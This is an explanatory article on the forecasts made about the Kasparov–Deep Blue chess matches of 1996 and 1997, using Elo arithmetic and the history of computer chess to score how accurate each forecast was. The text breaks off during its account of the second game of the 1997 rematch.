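# Predictions that Kasparov would beat Deep Blue in the 1996 and 1997 chess matches

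## Chess machines and the forecasts made about them before 1996

Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, played two six-game matches against Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, and most experts had forecast that he would win both. He won the first, in Philadelphia in February 1996, by 4–2, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. He lost the second, in New York in May 1997, by 3½–2½, which was the first time a reigning champion had lost a match to a machine under tournament conditions.

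Some of those experts made match forecasts, naming the winner or score of a particular match. Others, over the forty years before, made timing forecasts, naming a year by which a machine would beat the world champion. A recorded forecast was published before anyone knew the result, while a recalled forecast was reported by its author only afterwards. The difference matters because people who know the result may remember their forecasts as more accurate than they were.

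### How a chess program chose a move

A chess program of the time had two main parts, a search and an evaluation function. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) traces the design largely to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who described it in 1950. From the current position, the program generates every legal move, then every reply to each move, and so on. One move by one side is called a ply. There are far too many possible games to search to the end, so the program stops at some depth and uses the evaluation function to score each position it has reached. The function counts the pieces and pawns and adjusts the total for features such as pawn structure and control of the centre. The program then works backwards from these scores, assuming that the opponent will always choose the move that is worst for the program and that it will choose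 the best for itself. It plays the move that ends up with the highest score.

Searching deeper quickly becomes difficult because a typical position has about 38 legal moves, so each further ply multiplies the number of positions by 38. Alpha-beta pruning reduces this factor to about six by dropping a move as soon as one sufficiently good reply to it turns up. A machine six times as fast can then search one ply deeper in the same time, and one a thousand times as fast can search a little under four plies deeper, since six to the power of 3.86 is about 1,000.

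Deeper search made chess programs stronger. A program that stops at eight plies may count a knight as won for a pawn on the eighth and play for that position, although the opponent can recapture on the ninth. Programmers fixed the worst of these errors by following sequences of captures until the position settled. In the 1970s they also found that a program's rating rose almost in a straight line with its search depth, by about 200 points a ply. After that they concentrated on speed, because engineers could build faster hardware but nobody knew how to write down a grandmaster's judgement.

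### What a rating means

The ratings in question are Elo ratings, numbers for playing strength. Regan (2017), in *Chess and Informatics*, dates their invention by Arpad Elo to the 1950s and their adoption by the World Chess Federation to 1971. Only the difference between two players' ratings matters. If one player leads by d points, that player's expected share of the points is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

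Under the Elo formula, equally rated players should each score half the points. A player rated 120 points higher should score 1/(1 + 10^(−0.3)), or about two thirds, of the points. Over six games that is 4–2 on average, but in so short a match the weaker player will sometimes win.

An average tournament player was rated about 1,500 on this scale, a master 2,200, most grandmasters 2,500 or more, and Kasparov about 2,800. David Levy, a Scottish international master (the title below grandmaster) who wrote widely on computer chess, reported in a magazine column, *The intelligent gamer* (1984), that the best programs of 1974 played just above 1,600 and the best of 1978 at around 1,850. Belle, a machine from Bell Labs, reached 2,203 in September 1983.

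### From Deep Thought to Deep Blue

Deep Blue began as a student project. In 1985 Feng-hsiung Hsu, then at Carnegie Mellon University, set out to put a chess move generator on a single chip. He and three fellow students used the chip to build a machine called ChipTest and then, in 1988, Deep Thought. They had no official sponsor, and they admitted that their evaluation function was cruder than those of the top commercial machines. They set most of the function's 120 or so weights automatically, by looking for values that made the machine's moves match those in 900 master games. But Deep Thought was fast, examining about 750,000 positions a second.

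At a press conference in Paris in January 1988, Kasparov was asked whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000. "No way," he said, and he offered his advice to any grandmaster who had difficulties with computers. Ten months later, at a tournament in Long Beach, California, Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, a grandmaster and former contender for the world title. The quotation comes from Hsu and colleagues, who built Deep Thought. They printed it in 1990, after the machine's win, and reported Larsen's defeat in the next paragraph.

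Kasparov played Deep Thought in October 1989, in a two-game exhibition in New York. The machine ran on six processors and searched more than two million positions a second. Kasparov won both games quite easily. Hsu and colleagues had expected to lose but found the machine's play disappointing. In February 1990 Deep Thought stayed level with Anatoly Karpov, the previous champion, for about fifty moves, then blundered in a drawn position and lost.

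By then IBM had taken on the project. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* attributes the company's interest to the recognition that beating the world champion would bring. Progress was slower than the designers had hoped. Hsu's slides, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, show that full-scale design work on the new chip began only in 1992 and that the first release chip, the one for the 1996 match, dates from 1995. In an interview three weeks after that match, Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* (1996), the team said the machine searched every line to a depth of 12 plies and some lines further. Murray Campbell, one of the original students, estimated that playing close to the champion's level required searching 100 million positions a second.

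### Simon and Newell, and Levy's bet

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence research, made the oldest of the famous forecasts of when a computer would become world chess champion, and theirs missed by the most. At a meeting in 1957, and in the journal *Operations Research* in 1958, they predicted that a computer would hold the title within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition" (quoted in Sullivan 1997, *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*). A correspondent teased them in the same journal. *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* opens with the rule, "Never make negative predictions." Simon never recanted. In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*), he called the predictions a success as futurology and said he would make them again for the same reasons.

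When the ten years ended in the summer of 1968, programs had only recently reached the standard of an average tournament player, rated more than a thousand points below the champion. That August, Levy beat John McCarthy, another founder of the field, in a casual game at a party in Edinburgh. McCarthy replied that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy, who was earning £895 a year, offered to bet £500 against it, and their host, Donald Michie, took on half of McCarthy's stake. Seymour Papert of MIT and the programmer Ed Kozdrowicki later joined for £250 each, and Michie doubled his share, bringing the total to £1,250.

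Levy recalled these details in 2005 for the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), and said that nobody had ever put the terms in writing. His accounts differ on where Michie was sitting. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) puts him a couple of feet away, while in 2005 Levy said about ten. But Levy publicised the wager well before it fell due, so the forecast itself was on record. He won the bet in Toronto in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7, the leading program from Northwestern University, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. The optimists had now been wrong a second time, even though beating Levy was a far easier goal than beating the world champion.

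Levy's own opinion changed considerably. In the early 1970s he wrote that an electronic world champion "belongs only in the pages of a science fiction book". By 1979 he told *Omni* magazine that a computer would certainly become a "terrifyingly good world champion" in due course. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* reprints both statements. In 1984 he forecast that a program would beat a grandmaster in a tournament game within ten years, and Deep Thought did so in four. He also made a forecast for the 1996 match.

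### The dates on offer by the early 1990s

Experts disagreed widely in these years. According to the Computer History Museum, a panel at the 1984 conference of the Association for Computing Machinery could not agree whether a computer would ever defeat the best human player. In their 1991 book *How Computers Play Chess*, Levy and Monty Newborn published a larger survey, in which 43 computer scientists and strong players at the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton predicted when a program would beat the world champion. Jay Whitley relayed the figures to a chess newsgroup in the thread *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps, 1993). The average answer was 2005, and Whitley estimated the median at about 2000. One respondent said never, and Hsu said 1994. Levy said 2014, although his own 1986 extrapolation of program ratings had pointed to 1994 and, according to the Chessprogramming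 wiki, he lost 0–4 to Deep Thought in the year of the survey.

The forecasts varied partly because some were about a single game and others about a match. A champion can lose one game through an oversight, but a machine needs sustained strength to win a match. One person in the newsgroup guessed 1996 for a single game and 2020 for a match, and another guessed 1993 and 2003. Tony Marsland, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, made the same distinction in a panel paper, Levinson, Hsu and colleagues (1991), *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence*. He expected the champion to lose an informal game within a decade and a 12-game match within twenty-five years.

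Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on technology, came close in predicting when a machine would beat the world champion. Later accounts often give his prediction as 1998, but the timeline in his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, which he republished as *Chronology*, gives 2000. He repeated the forecast in *The virtual book revisited*, a *Library Journal* column of February 1993 that he reposted in 2024, writing that it would happen "by the end of the decade". He based this on the leading machine's rating, which had risen from 2,400 to 2,600 in about three years, and the champion's, which was 2,800.

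### The Scientific American article of 1990

Hsu and colleagues, who built the machines, made the forecast that did most to raise expectations. In October 1990 they wrote in *Scientific American* that their next machine would search a billion positions a second, more than a thousand times Deep Thought's speed, and would probably play its first game in 1992. By the figures above, a thousandfold gain in speed adds nearly four plies, at 200 points each, which would raise Deep Thought's rating of 2,600 by about 800 points to 3,400. This was on the condition that the observed relation between speed and strength held. They also wrote that with other planned improvements the machine would beat the champion, "perhaps as soon as 1992".

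Kasparov had told them privately that such a machine might beat ordinary grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" He argued that the very best players would prepare to exploit a machine's particular weaknesses. The article printed his remarks in 1990, so they count as a recorded forecast.

Pierre Nolot, a French commentator, questioned why the article mentioned only a serious challenge to Kasparov when a machine rated 3,400 would take about 24 points out of 25 from him. The Elo formula supports his estimate, since a lead of 600 points gives an expected score of 97 per cent. Alliot (1990), in *Feng's (Deep Thought) article in Scientific American (long)*, translated the objection for the chess newsgroup. Hsu replied within two days that the figure was a "simple minded extrapolation" and that the authors had reservations about it.

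Few readers seem to have kept the reservations in mind. In the 1996 interview, Scientific American said the team had promised a rating of 3,200 by 1992. Campbell denied it, saying that many people had misread a graph and that the article had carefully qualified its numbers. He was right about the qualifications, and Hsu's reply shows that the doubts were not an afterthought. But the article's text gives a rating higher than 3,200 and also mentions 1992. Chung-Jen Tan, who managed the project at IBM, said the work had taken longer than expected.

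The delay explains only part of the error. A machine searching 100 million positions a second has a tenth of the planned speed, which by the article's arithmetic makes its search about 1.3 plies shallower and its rating about 260 points lower. That should still have left Deep Blue above 3,100 in 1996, but Tan said the team's goal for the match had been about 2,800. The most likely explanation is that the rule of 200 points per ply, which was drawn from much weaker programs, did not hold at the top of the scale.

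### What the missed dates were worth

The table compares the main timing forecasts with 1997, the year a machine won a match. All were published before then. They include one from Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery, which Compute! (1990) reported alongside the news of Kasparov's win over Deep Thought, and one from Robert Hyatt, who wrote the program Cray Blitz.

| Forecast | Made | Year named | Error |
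|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957–58 | 1968 | 29 years early |
| Levy, from program ratings | 1986 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Hsu, Edmonton survey | 1989 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Edmonton survey, median | 1989 | about 2000 | about 3 years late |
| Levy, Edmonton survey | 1989 | 2014 | 17 years late |
| Hsu and colleagues | 1990 | "perhaps" 1992 | 5 years early |
| Adams | 1990 | 1994 | 3 years early |
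| Kurzweil | 1990 | 2000 | 3 years late |
| Marsland, 12-game match | 1991 | 2016 | 19 years late |
| Hyatt | 1993 | 2010–2020 | 13–23 years late |

At the start of 1996, nobody could have filled in the last column. The predicted dates of 1968, 1992 and 1994 had passed, and the world champion was still human. Anyone who had bet against each date would have won every time, so a sceptic had an obvious reason to discount the next one, particularly when it came from the people building the machine.

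The more careful sceptics also argued from chess itself. Hyatt had given 2000 as his date in the Edmonton survey, and in the 1993 thread he postponed it by at least ten years. He had spent a couple of years on one small problem, the isolated passed pawn, which has no enemy pawns in its way and no neighbouring pawn to protect it. Hyatt could usually tell whether such a pawn would win or lose the game, but his program could not, because it could not search deeply enough. He also doubted that Deep Blue would reach a search depth of 14 plies. Jonathan Schaeffer, on the same panel as Marsland, thought it was easy to set up positions that a computer would evaluate wrongly even if it ran a thousand times faster, and he expected the usual methods to fall short in a match against the champion "for a long time to come".

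These were fair points about the evaluation function. The missed dates were weaker evidence than they seemed. Forecasters had misjudged the pace of progress, but the programs' ratings had kept rising, from about 1,600 in 1974 to 2,552 for Deep Thought in the summer of 1990. Forecasters who responded to the early misses by adding a decade or two were further from the actual date, 1997, than the optimists of 1990 were.

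## The 1996 match: the forecasts and the result

By February 1996 the dates the optimists had predicted had passed, and most people who followed computer chess expected Kasparov to win in Philadelphia. They agreed much less about the margin. *The Last Human Champion* (Chabris, 1996), a magazine article published five months after the match, reported expert forecasts ranging from 4–2 for the machine to 6–0 for Kasparov.

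The forecasts differed partly because almost nobody outside the project had seen Deep Blue play. The team could not run the whole machine until about two weeks before the first game, and the program still tended to fail about once every four hours. IBM also kept its training games secret. Kasparov heard of two of them through a leak and asked for the moves, but Tan refused. In Talks at Google (2019), a conversation about his book *Deep Thinking*, Kasparov called the machine he faced in Philadelphia a "black box". Its speed was also uncertain. In *Computer Challenges World's Chess Champion*, written the autumn before the match, Hopkins (1995) expected it to search up to a billion positions a second by February, but the finished machine searched about 100 million.

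Forecasters therefore had to reason from other programs. In the Harvard Cup, American grandmasters played computers with 25 minutes a side per game. The computers took 16 per cent of the points in 1989 and 35 per cent in 1995, going by the scores in Müller and Schaeffer's *Man Versus Machine* (2018). Most of the 1995 entrants were commercial programs on a single processor, so Deep Blue would presumably have done better. But the grandmasters had still won comfortably, Kasparov was stronger than any of them, and in Philadelphia he would have two hours for his first 40 moves.

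### The forecasts of a Kasparov win

David Levy made the boldest forecast, telling the magazine *Popular Science* before the match that Kasparov could win 6–0 if he wanted to, and adding, "I'd stake my life on it." Levy had experience with anti-computer strategy, which meant steering for closed, slow positions where programs of the time were thought to be weak. Müller and Schaeffer recount that in his 1984 match against Cray Blitz, his rule was to "do nothing but do it very well" and wait for the program to damage its own position. But he had lost 0–4 to Deep Thought in 1989.

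For Levy's forecast of a 6–0 score to be more likely than not, Kasparov would have needed at least an 89 per cent chance of winning each game, since 0.89 to the power of 6 is about a half. By the Elo formula, that means a rating lead of at least 365 points, which puts Deep Blue at 2,435 or lower. Deep Thought had already reached 2,552 in 1990, so the forecast made sense only if Kasparov could exploit weaknesses that ratings did not capture.

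Kasparov himself was confident. Hopkins reported in 1995 that Kasparov had always insisted he could beat any machine in a game of standard length, because the extra time would help him more than it helped the computer. He also argued that no mathematically valid criteria existed for evaluating a single move, let alone a position. Those views were recorded before the match. Just after it, a column in Time (1996) reported that Kasparov had said a computer would beat the best human in 2010 "or maybe never". A mutual friend told the columnist that Kasparov would gladly have offered odds of 1–10 on himself, perhaps even 1–100. Those odds imply a 91 and a 99 per cent chance of winning, but they are the friend's guess.

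Time's column also treats the prize money as a sign of Kasparov's confidence. He turned down a 60–40 split of the $500,000 between winner and loser, asked for winner-take-all and settled on 80–20. The deal is better evidence than the friend's guess because he agreed to it before the match, but it shows less than the column suggests. Moving $100,000 from the loser to the winner raises a player's average winnings whenever that player has more than an even chance, so the deal shows that Kasparov thought he was the favourite but gives little indication of how strong a favourite.

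Other recorded forecasts were more cautious. Four days before the match, the wire story *IBM supercomputer to take on world chess champion Kasparov* (Macklin, 1996) reported that Jeffrey Popyack, a computer scientist at Drexel University, was not ready to put his money on Deep Blue. He argued that a program works under strictly defined rules and struggles with intangibles.

On the opening day, The Independent's *Chess* column said the match came too early for Deep Blue. At the previous World Computer Championship, the machine had lost within a couple of moves of leaving its opening book, the store of prepared first moves, in a position it did not understand. The column said Kasparov would probably find more such positions. By Chabris's account, however, the machine that lost was the ageing Deep Thought II, so the loss was weak evidence about Deep Blue.

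Yasser Seirawan, the grandmaster who led the commentary in Philadelphia, had predicted a resounding victory for Kasparov. Reuters reported his forecast in *IBM computer beats chess champ Kasparov* (1996), an article on the first game published before the match was decided.

The most accurate forecast is also one of the less well documented. Raymond Keene, a British grandmaster, forecast 4–2 to Kasparov, but the evidence is his own statement fourteen months later. In Keene (1997), *Mind-bending*, a column predicting the same score for the rematch, he explained that computers calculated superbly but were poor at long-range planning. He based this partly on the 1996 games, so it may not have been his whole reasoning before that match. More than twenty years afterwards, Vladimir Kramnik, who later became world champion, recalled in a foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's book that he had been sure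 Kasparov would win both matches.

### The forecasts of a close match

Deep Blue's builders expected a much closer contest. Tan told Hopkins in 1995 that he expected a close match, and told Macklin just before the match that "we have a very good chance of winning". Three weeks after the match, Campbell told Scientific American that he had felt strongly beforehand that the machine would be as good as Kasparov. Campbell was recalling his forecast after the result, but Tan's earlier statements make it easier to believe. Tan's stated goal of a rating around 2,800, Kasparov's level, is also consistent with it.

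Campbell also admitted that he was quite uncertain. The computer could calculate perfectly in certain positions, while Kasparov had intuition and understanding, and it was hard to predict how such different strengths would match up. He said some people had predicted a large win for Deep Blue, but neither he nor Chabris named them. Hopkins describes a heated debate in the chess newsgroups of 1995 over whether any human had a chance against such speed, so the opinion was circulating before the match.

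### The games

Kasparov lost the first game, on 10 February, and with it any chance of a 6–0 score. On move 23 Deep Blue offered a pawn to break up his pawn structure. Kasparov wrote in *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* (1996) that he had thought no computer would make such a move, because computers could not see the long-term consequences of changes in the pawns. He later learned that Deep Blue had calculated six moves ahead, to the point where it won the pawn back. This was a problem for forecasters who relied on computers' poor judgement, because a deep enough search could find the right move without any judgement about pawn structure.

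Opinions differed on whether the machine had played well or Kasparov badly. Seirawan asked how Kasparov could play "such a horrible game", while Kasparov called it a masterpiece by the machine. *Kasparov vs. DEEP BLUE* (Popyack, 1996), an eyewitness account, reports that Kasparov also blamed himself for not taking his opponent seriously enough. After the result, Seirawan told Reuters that he was seriously rethinking his prediction. Frederic Friedel, Kasparov's computer coach, told Time that they had faced the theoretical possibility of an invincible machine and six losses.

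For the other five games Kasparov tried to avoid giving the computer "any concrete goal to calculate toward". He wrote that it played without a plan if it could not find a way to win material or attack the king. He won the second game in six hours and drew the next two, although he needed a sacrifice to save the fourth after Deep Blue turned the game around. After four games the score was 2–2.

In the fifth game Kasparov offered a draw on move 23 because he was short of time and thought playing for a win would be risky. Deep Blue's evaluation slightly favoured Kasparov, but the team refused because it wanted to learn more about the machine. Deep Blue then made a series of weak moves and lost. Kasparov won the sixth game even more convincingly, gradually taking space until Deep Blue's pieces could barely move. Viswanathan Anand, whom Kasparov had beaten in a title match the previous autumn,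 said he preferred his own five positions per second to the computer's much faster search.

### How the forecasts scored

Kasparov had won three games, lost one and drawn two.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Recorded or recalled | Against the 4–2 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy | Kasparov could win 6–0 | Recorded | Right winner, two points too many |
| Kasparov | He would win | Recorded | Right |
| Seirawan | Resounding Kasparov win | Recorded, in print after game 1 | Right winner, margin too confident |
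| The Independent | Too early for Deep Blue | Recorded | Right |
| Tan | Very close, good chance for Deep Blue | Recorded | Close for four games |
| Keene | Kasparov 4–2 | Recalled in 1997 | Exact |
| Campbell | Equal strength | Recalled in March 1996 | One point too many for Deep Blue |
| Kramnik | Kasparov would win | Recalled in 2018 | Right |

Keene was probably lucky to get the exact score right. If the Deep Blue team had accepted the draw in the fifth game and Kasparov had still won the sixth, he would have won the match 3½–2½. A rating lead of 120 points makes 4–2 the average score, but if a third of games are drawn, as they were in Philadelphia, it produces exactly 4–2 in only about 21 per cent of six-game matches. Even a forecaster who knew that Kasparov was 120 points stronger would therefore often have missed the exact score.

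By the same arithmetic, the result is only weak evidence against Campbell's forecast. If the two sides had been equal, with a win, a draw and a loss each having a one-third chance in every game, Kasparov would still have scored 4–2 or better in about 23 per cent of matches. The best single estimate from the result is that Deep Blue played at about 2,680, 120 points below both Kasparov and the team's goal, but six games are too few to rule out that it was his equal.

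Levy's forecast that Kasparov could win 6–0 at will was the least accurate, although he named the right winner. Deep Blue won one game and drew two. Levy seems to have changed his mind quickly. During the match he compared Deep Blue's style with that of Bobby Fischer, the former world champion, as Maclean's reported in *Chess Master Beats Computer* (1996).

### Another five to ten years

After the third game, Michael Hasday wrote in the student newspaper *The Daily Pennsylvanian* that Kasparov had been the odds-on favourite before the match and that people still expected him to win. The experts he spoke to in Philadelphia expected computers to overtake the top players in five to ten years, and most thought this was a worry for Kasparov's successors rather than for Kasparov. Tan disagreed, saying with a smile, "It could be this week."

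Tony Marsland told Maclean's that computers would be able to beat any human being in "another five or 10 years" (between 2001 and 2006), the same range the experts gave. In 1991 he had given computers twenty-five years to win a 12-game match against the champion, so his new date was at least a decade earlier.

The accuracy of these estimates depends on what "beat" means. A machine won a match against the champion only fifteen months later. But Hasday's experts were talking partly about when computers would beat the top human "handily", and their range for that was about right. Kasparov drew two matches with commercial programs in 2003. Kramnik drew with one in 2002, lost to it in 2006, and thought that humans had no chance at all by around 2010.

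The Independent came closest to predicting the date of Deep Blue's first match win. On the opening day of the 1996 match, it wrote "Give it a year", after which human domination might end. In a March 1996 essay, Kasparov wrote that he thought he had "a few years left", a large revision from "2010 or maybe never". His later accounts are gloomier. In the Google conversation he said it was clear after the first game that the rest would be a matter of time, and in MIT Technology Review's *I Was There When AI Mastered Chess* (2022) he called that loss "the writing on the wall". In the 1996 essay, however, he wrote that he was reassured once he understood how the machine had found its pawn sacrifice, and the essay is the better guide to what he believed before the rematch.

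### Had Kasparov solved the machine?

Kasparov's two closing wins suggested to many people that he had learned how to beat Deep Blue. He had started with no games to study and learned how his opponent played during the match. *The soul of a chess machine* (Peterson, 1996) describes how he came to avoid complications, give the machine no targets and increase his advantage little by little. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and chess expert at Carnegie Mellon, said that nobody had seen Kasparov play this way before. If Kasparov won because he had learned how to beat Deep Blue, a longer match would have gone even better for him.

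But the score could equally mean that the machine was already close. *Deeper Blue handicaps the match* (1997), a Science Musings column from just before the rematch, said Kasparov had "squeaked out" a victory after four even games. Berliner himself said the team had done much better than he expected. Hsu thought Deep Blue might win next time even without changes, and it did have some chance. If it were rated 120 points below Kasparov and a third of games were drawn, it would win about 9 per cent of six-game matches.

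The sixth game is good evidence that Kasparov had found a real weakness in Deep Blue. It is better evidence than the order of the wins and losses, which could easily have been chance. But he had learned to beat one version of a program that its builders could change. They had made few changes during the match because they had no time to test them. Joel Benjamin, the grandmaster who trained the machine, said they had only scratched the surface of teaching it chess.

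Joe Hoane, the team's programmer, also thought that he and Hsu could make the search up to five times faster. By the old rule that each extra ply of search depth adds 200 rating points, a fivefold speedup would add about 180 points. Even half that gain would have removed most of a 120-point deficit.

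## The 1997 rematch: the forecasts and the upset

IBM's team had fifteen months to improve Deep Blue before the rematch, which ran from 3 to 11 May 1997 in New York. The winner would receive $700,000. According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997), most experts expected Kasparov to win again with at least four of the six points, as he had in Philadelphia. In effect, these experts assumed that the machine had closed none of the 120-point rating gap implied by that result.

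The computer scientists Jonathan Schaeffer and Aske Plaat published their report after the match, so their summary of expert opinion is a recollection. It is probably accurate, because forecasts published beforehand are consistent with it.

They attributed the confidence mainly to the 1996 match, in which Kasparov had seemed to get stronger toward the end. He was also in excellent form. At the Linares tournament he had just scored 8½ out of 11 and beaten the players who finished second to sixth, and his rating had reached a record 2,820. But good form was a weak reason to expect a bigger win, because 20 extra rating points are worth only about a sixth of a point over six games.

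### The forecasts of another Kasparov win

Raymond Keene again forecast a 4–2 win for Kasparov, this time in print two weeks before the match. He conceded that Kasparov would stand little chance if chess were only calculation. His forecast still relied on computers' weakness at planning, and also on what Kasparov had learned about them in Philadelphia.

Other recorded forecasts gave a favourite but no score. On the eve of the match, Hartston (1997) called Kasparov "a clear favourite" in *Go for its plug, Garry!*, an article for The Independent. The United States Chess Federation wrote in its online preview that the computer would be even better this time but that experts still favoured Kasparov.

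Robert Levinson, first author of the 1991 panel paper on chess and artificial intelligence, was also confident that Kasparov would win. In UC Santa Cruz's *Deep Blue Inspires Deep Thinking About Artificial Intelligence By Computer Scientist*, he said a win for the machine would be "mind-blowing". He expected a stiff challenge but pointed out that Kasparov had never lost a world championship match. That record was entirely against human opponents.

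In late April, Mark Crowther wrote in his online newsletter, The Week in Chess (1997), that Kasparov started as favourite because nobody outside the project knew how strong the computer was. Not knowing one player's strength is normally a reason to make a less confident forecast, not to favour the other player. Crowther seems to have started from the 1996 result and waited for evidence of a change, although he warned that "a huge improvement might be seen".

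The same issue carried results for ordinary programs from the Aegon tournament in The Hague, where 50 humans had just played 50 programs over six rounds. The programs won by only 151½ to 148½, and the grandmasters scored 72 per cent. Crowther concluded that predictions of computer domination within two years were "very wide of the mark" unless something changed radically, and he said Deep Blue's far greater speed would test that. He also noticed that some humans had tried to adapt their game to the computer and "just ended up playing bad chess".

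Yasser Seirawan scored 5½ out of 6 at that tournament and then went to New York to commentate on the match. In August, in his half of the two-part article *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), he recalled that he had expected Kasparov to win "quite easily" and the outcome had stunned him. His recollection is easy to believe because he had made much the same forecast in 1996 and had nothing to gain from admitting a mistake.

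Two more forecasts are known only from later recollections. Lake (1997), writing in a University of Alberta publication less than three weeks after the match, recalled predicting a 4–2 win for Kasparov. Vladimir Kramnik wrote in his foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's book that he had been sure Kasparov would win both matches and had not taken computers too seriously at the time.

Kasparov's own statements are harder to interpret. At a press conference two days before the first game, he said that he had joked in Philadelphia because he had no doubts about the result, but was "no longer in laughing mood". Tan had just told the same audience that the new machine was much stronger. HackerNoon's *Machines That Play (Post Deep Blue)* takes the remarks from a book by Goodman and Keene. Kasparov's remarks sound cautious but include no forecast. Weber's *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ* (1997)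 reports that he told reporters after the last game, "I was sure I would win". This recalled forecast is more confident than anything he said at the press conference, but it fits a remark that The Christian Science Monitor's *Taking on Deep Blue* (1997) reported after the second game, that he needed to play a computer only a few times to find its weaknesses.

### Who disagreed

No serious printed forecast of a Deep Blue win from outside IBM has become well known. Chet Raymo came closest with a joke in his Science Musings column of 24 March, an invented interview in which the computer promised to beat Kasparov "If not this time, then a year from now", or else the year after that. The timing was a good forecast, but it was useless for predicting the May match because either result would have fitted it.

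Hartston gave nearly the same dates in earnest. He thought Kasparov had "no more than a couple of years" left, because computers' playing strength had risen steadily with their speed, which doubled every 18 months. He added that Kasparov was almost alone among top players in believing that anyone could hold off the machines for much longer. Hartston wrongly picked Kasparov to win in 1997, but he expected a computer to beat him by about 1999.

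The most useful outside estimate came from Monty Newborn, who supervised the match officials. He told Comeau in an interview in *On the scene with Deep Blue II* that he rated the 1996 machine at 2,700 and Kasparov at around 2,800, and that doubling the machine's speed probably added at least 60 points. That would leave Kasparov ahead by 40 points or less. The old rule of 200 points per ply gives a similar gain of about 77 points.

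Newborn did not name a winner, and he said that Kasparov was playing the best chess of his life. But by his numbers, the match would be much closer than most experts expected. With a 40-point rating lead, Kasparov would score an average of 3.3 points out of six. If a third of games were drawn, Deep Blue would win about 27 per cent of such matches, compared with 9 per cent if the gap were 120 points. And Newborn had counted only the machine's extra speed, not any improvement in its knowledge of chess.

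IBM's team was optimistic. Tan told Discover, for *Deeper Blue?*, that he had "very high confidence that we will do very well", though he did not quite predict victory. Schaeffer and Plaat reported after the match that Joel Benjamin's testing had convinced him the machine could play much better than it did in the first game. Hsu and Campbell do not seem to have published forecasts. Joe Hoane was more modest, saying that the machine "just knows a few things about chess", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Fans Are a Curious Match at Deep Blue, Kasparov Face-Off* (1997). Outsiders had some reason to discount Tan's confidence, because he had also been confident in 1996.

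### What forecasters could know about the machine

Schaeffer and Plaat wrote that before the match the public knew only that the new Deep Blue had a remade chess chip and that Benjamin had been working on Deep Blue full-time since August 1996. IBM also gave its speed as about 200 million positions a second, twice the 1996 figure. Raymo had heard that it had easily beaten its predecessor in a practice game. A smaller version, Deep Blue Junior, had toured the country playing exhibition games, but these were a poor guide to the full machine.

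The New York Times article *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997) reported the rest a week after the match. In early March 1996, Tan had written a page-and-a-half list of possible improvements, including a better evaluation function, more opening moves and endgame data, and ways to exploit an opponent's shortage of time and disguise the machine's own plans. Three more grandmasters, Miguel Illescas, John Fedorowicz and Nick de Firmian, had worked on Deep Blue's openings during the last two months of preparation. Sadler (2024), in *Deep Blue rediscovered*, adds that the team increased the evaluation function's features from 6,400 to 8,000 and wrote software to help tune it.

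At least one of the team's secrets might well have made a forecaster more confident in Kasparov. In February 1997, three months before the match, the team discovered that Deep Blue was calculating with a queen that was not on the board. The fault was in Hsu's new chip, and the team took until mid-March to correct for it.

Even the published information was unreliable. Keene gave the machine's speed as 1 billion positions a second, five times IBM's figure, and repeated it during the match in Keene (1997), *Oblueterated*. Hartston wrote that the 1996 machine had examined two million positions a second, when the true figure was about 100 million. *Discover* reported that Tan would not bother making the machine faster, but a new chip had been the team's first priority since the previous spring.

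Keene's figure may have been the combined speed of the machine's 512 chess chips. Sadler gives the speed of each chip as 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, which makes more than 1,000 million in total. But the machine's peak during the match was 330 million, so it evidently could not keep all the chips working at full speed. The error had little effect on Keene's forecast, because he was relying on the machine to plan poorly, and IBM had published almost nothing about its planning.

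### How opinion moved during the match

The results below come from the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*. The last column gives Kasparov's chance of going on to win the match, assuming he was 120 points stronger and a third of games were drawn, and ignoring the small advantage of playing White. On those assumptions, his chance before the first game was 80 per cent.

| Game | Date | White | Result | Score, Kasparov first | Kasparov's chance afterwards |
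|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 May | Kasparov | Kasparov won | 1–0 | 90% |
| 2 | 4 May | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won | 1–1 | 72% |
| 3 | 6 May | Kasparov | Draw | 1½–1½ | 67% |
| 4 | 7 May | Deep Blue | Draw | 2–2 | 58% |
| 5 | 10 May | Kasparov | Draw | 2½–2½ | 50% |
| 6 | 11 May | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won | 2½–3½ | 0% |

In the first game Kasparov gave up a rook for a minor piece and a pawn, a kind of trade that computers were notoriously bad at judging, and won the endgame with his pawns. Schaeffer and Plaat wrote that everyone then seemed to be predicting a rout. Hartston (1997), in *Kasparov puts clear blue water between man and machine*, judged from this game that Deep Blue was no match for Kasparov, though he thought it would be very dangerous in the remaining games. Later analysis showed that Deep Blue could have drawn the first game after the exchange of queens.

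Opinion reversed the next day. Kasparov chose a closed position, the usual anti-computer strategy, and Deep Blue slowly restricted his play until he resigned. Chabris writes in *Brave New Chess World* that the result shocked even Deep Blue's developers. On move 37 the machine could have won material with its queen, but it played a quiet bishop move that denied Kasparov any counterplay. He said that only the best players in the world could have found that move.

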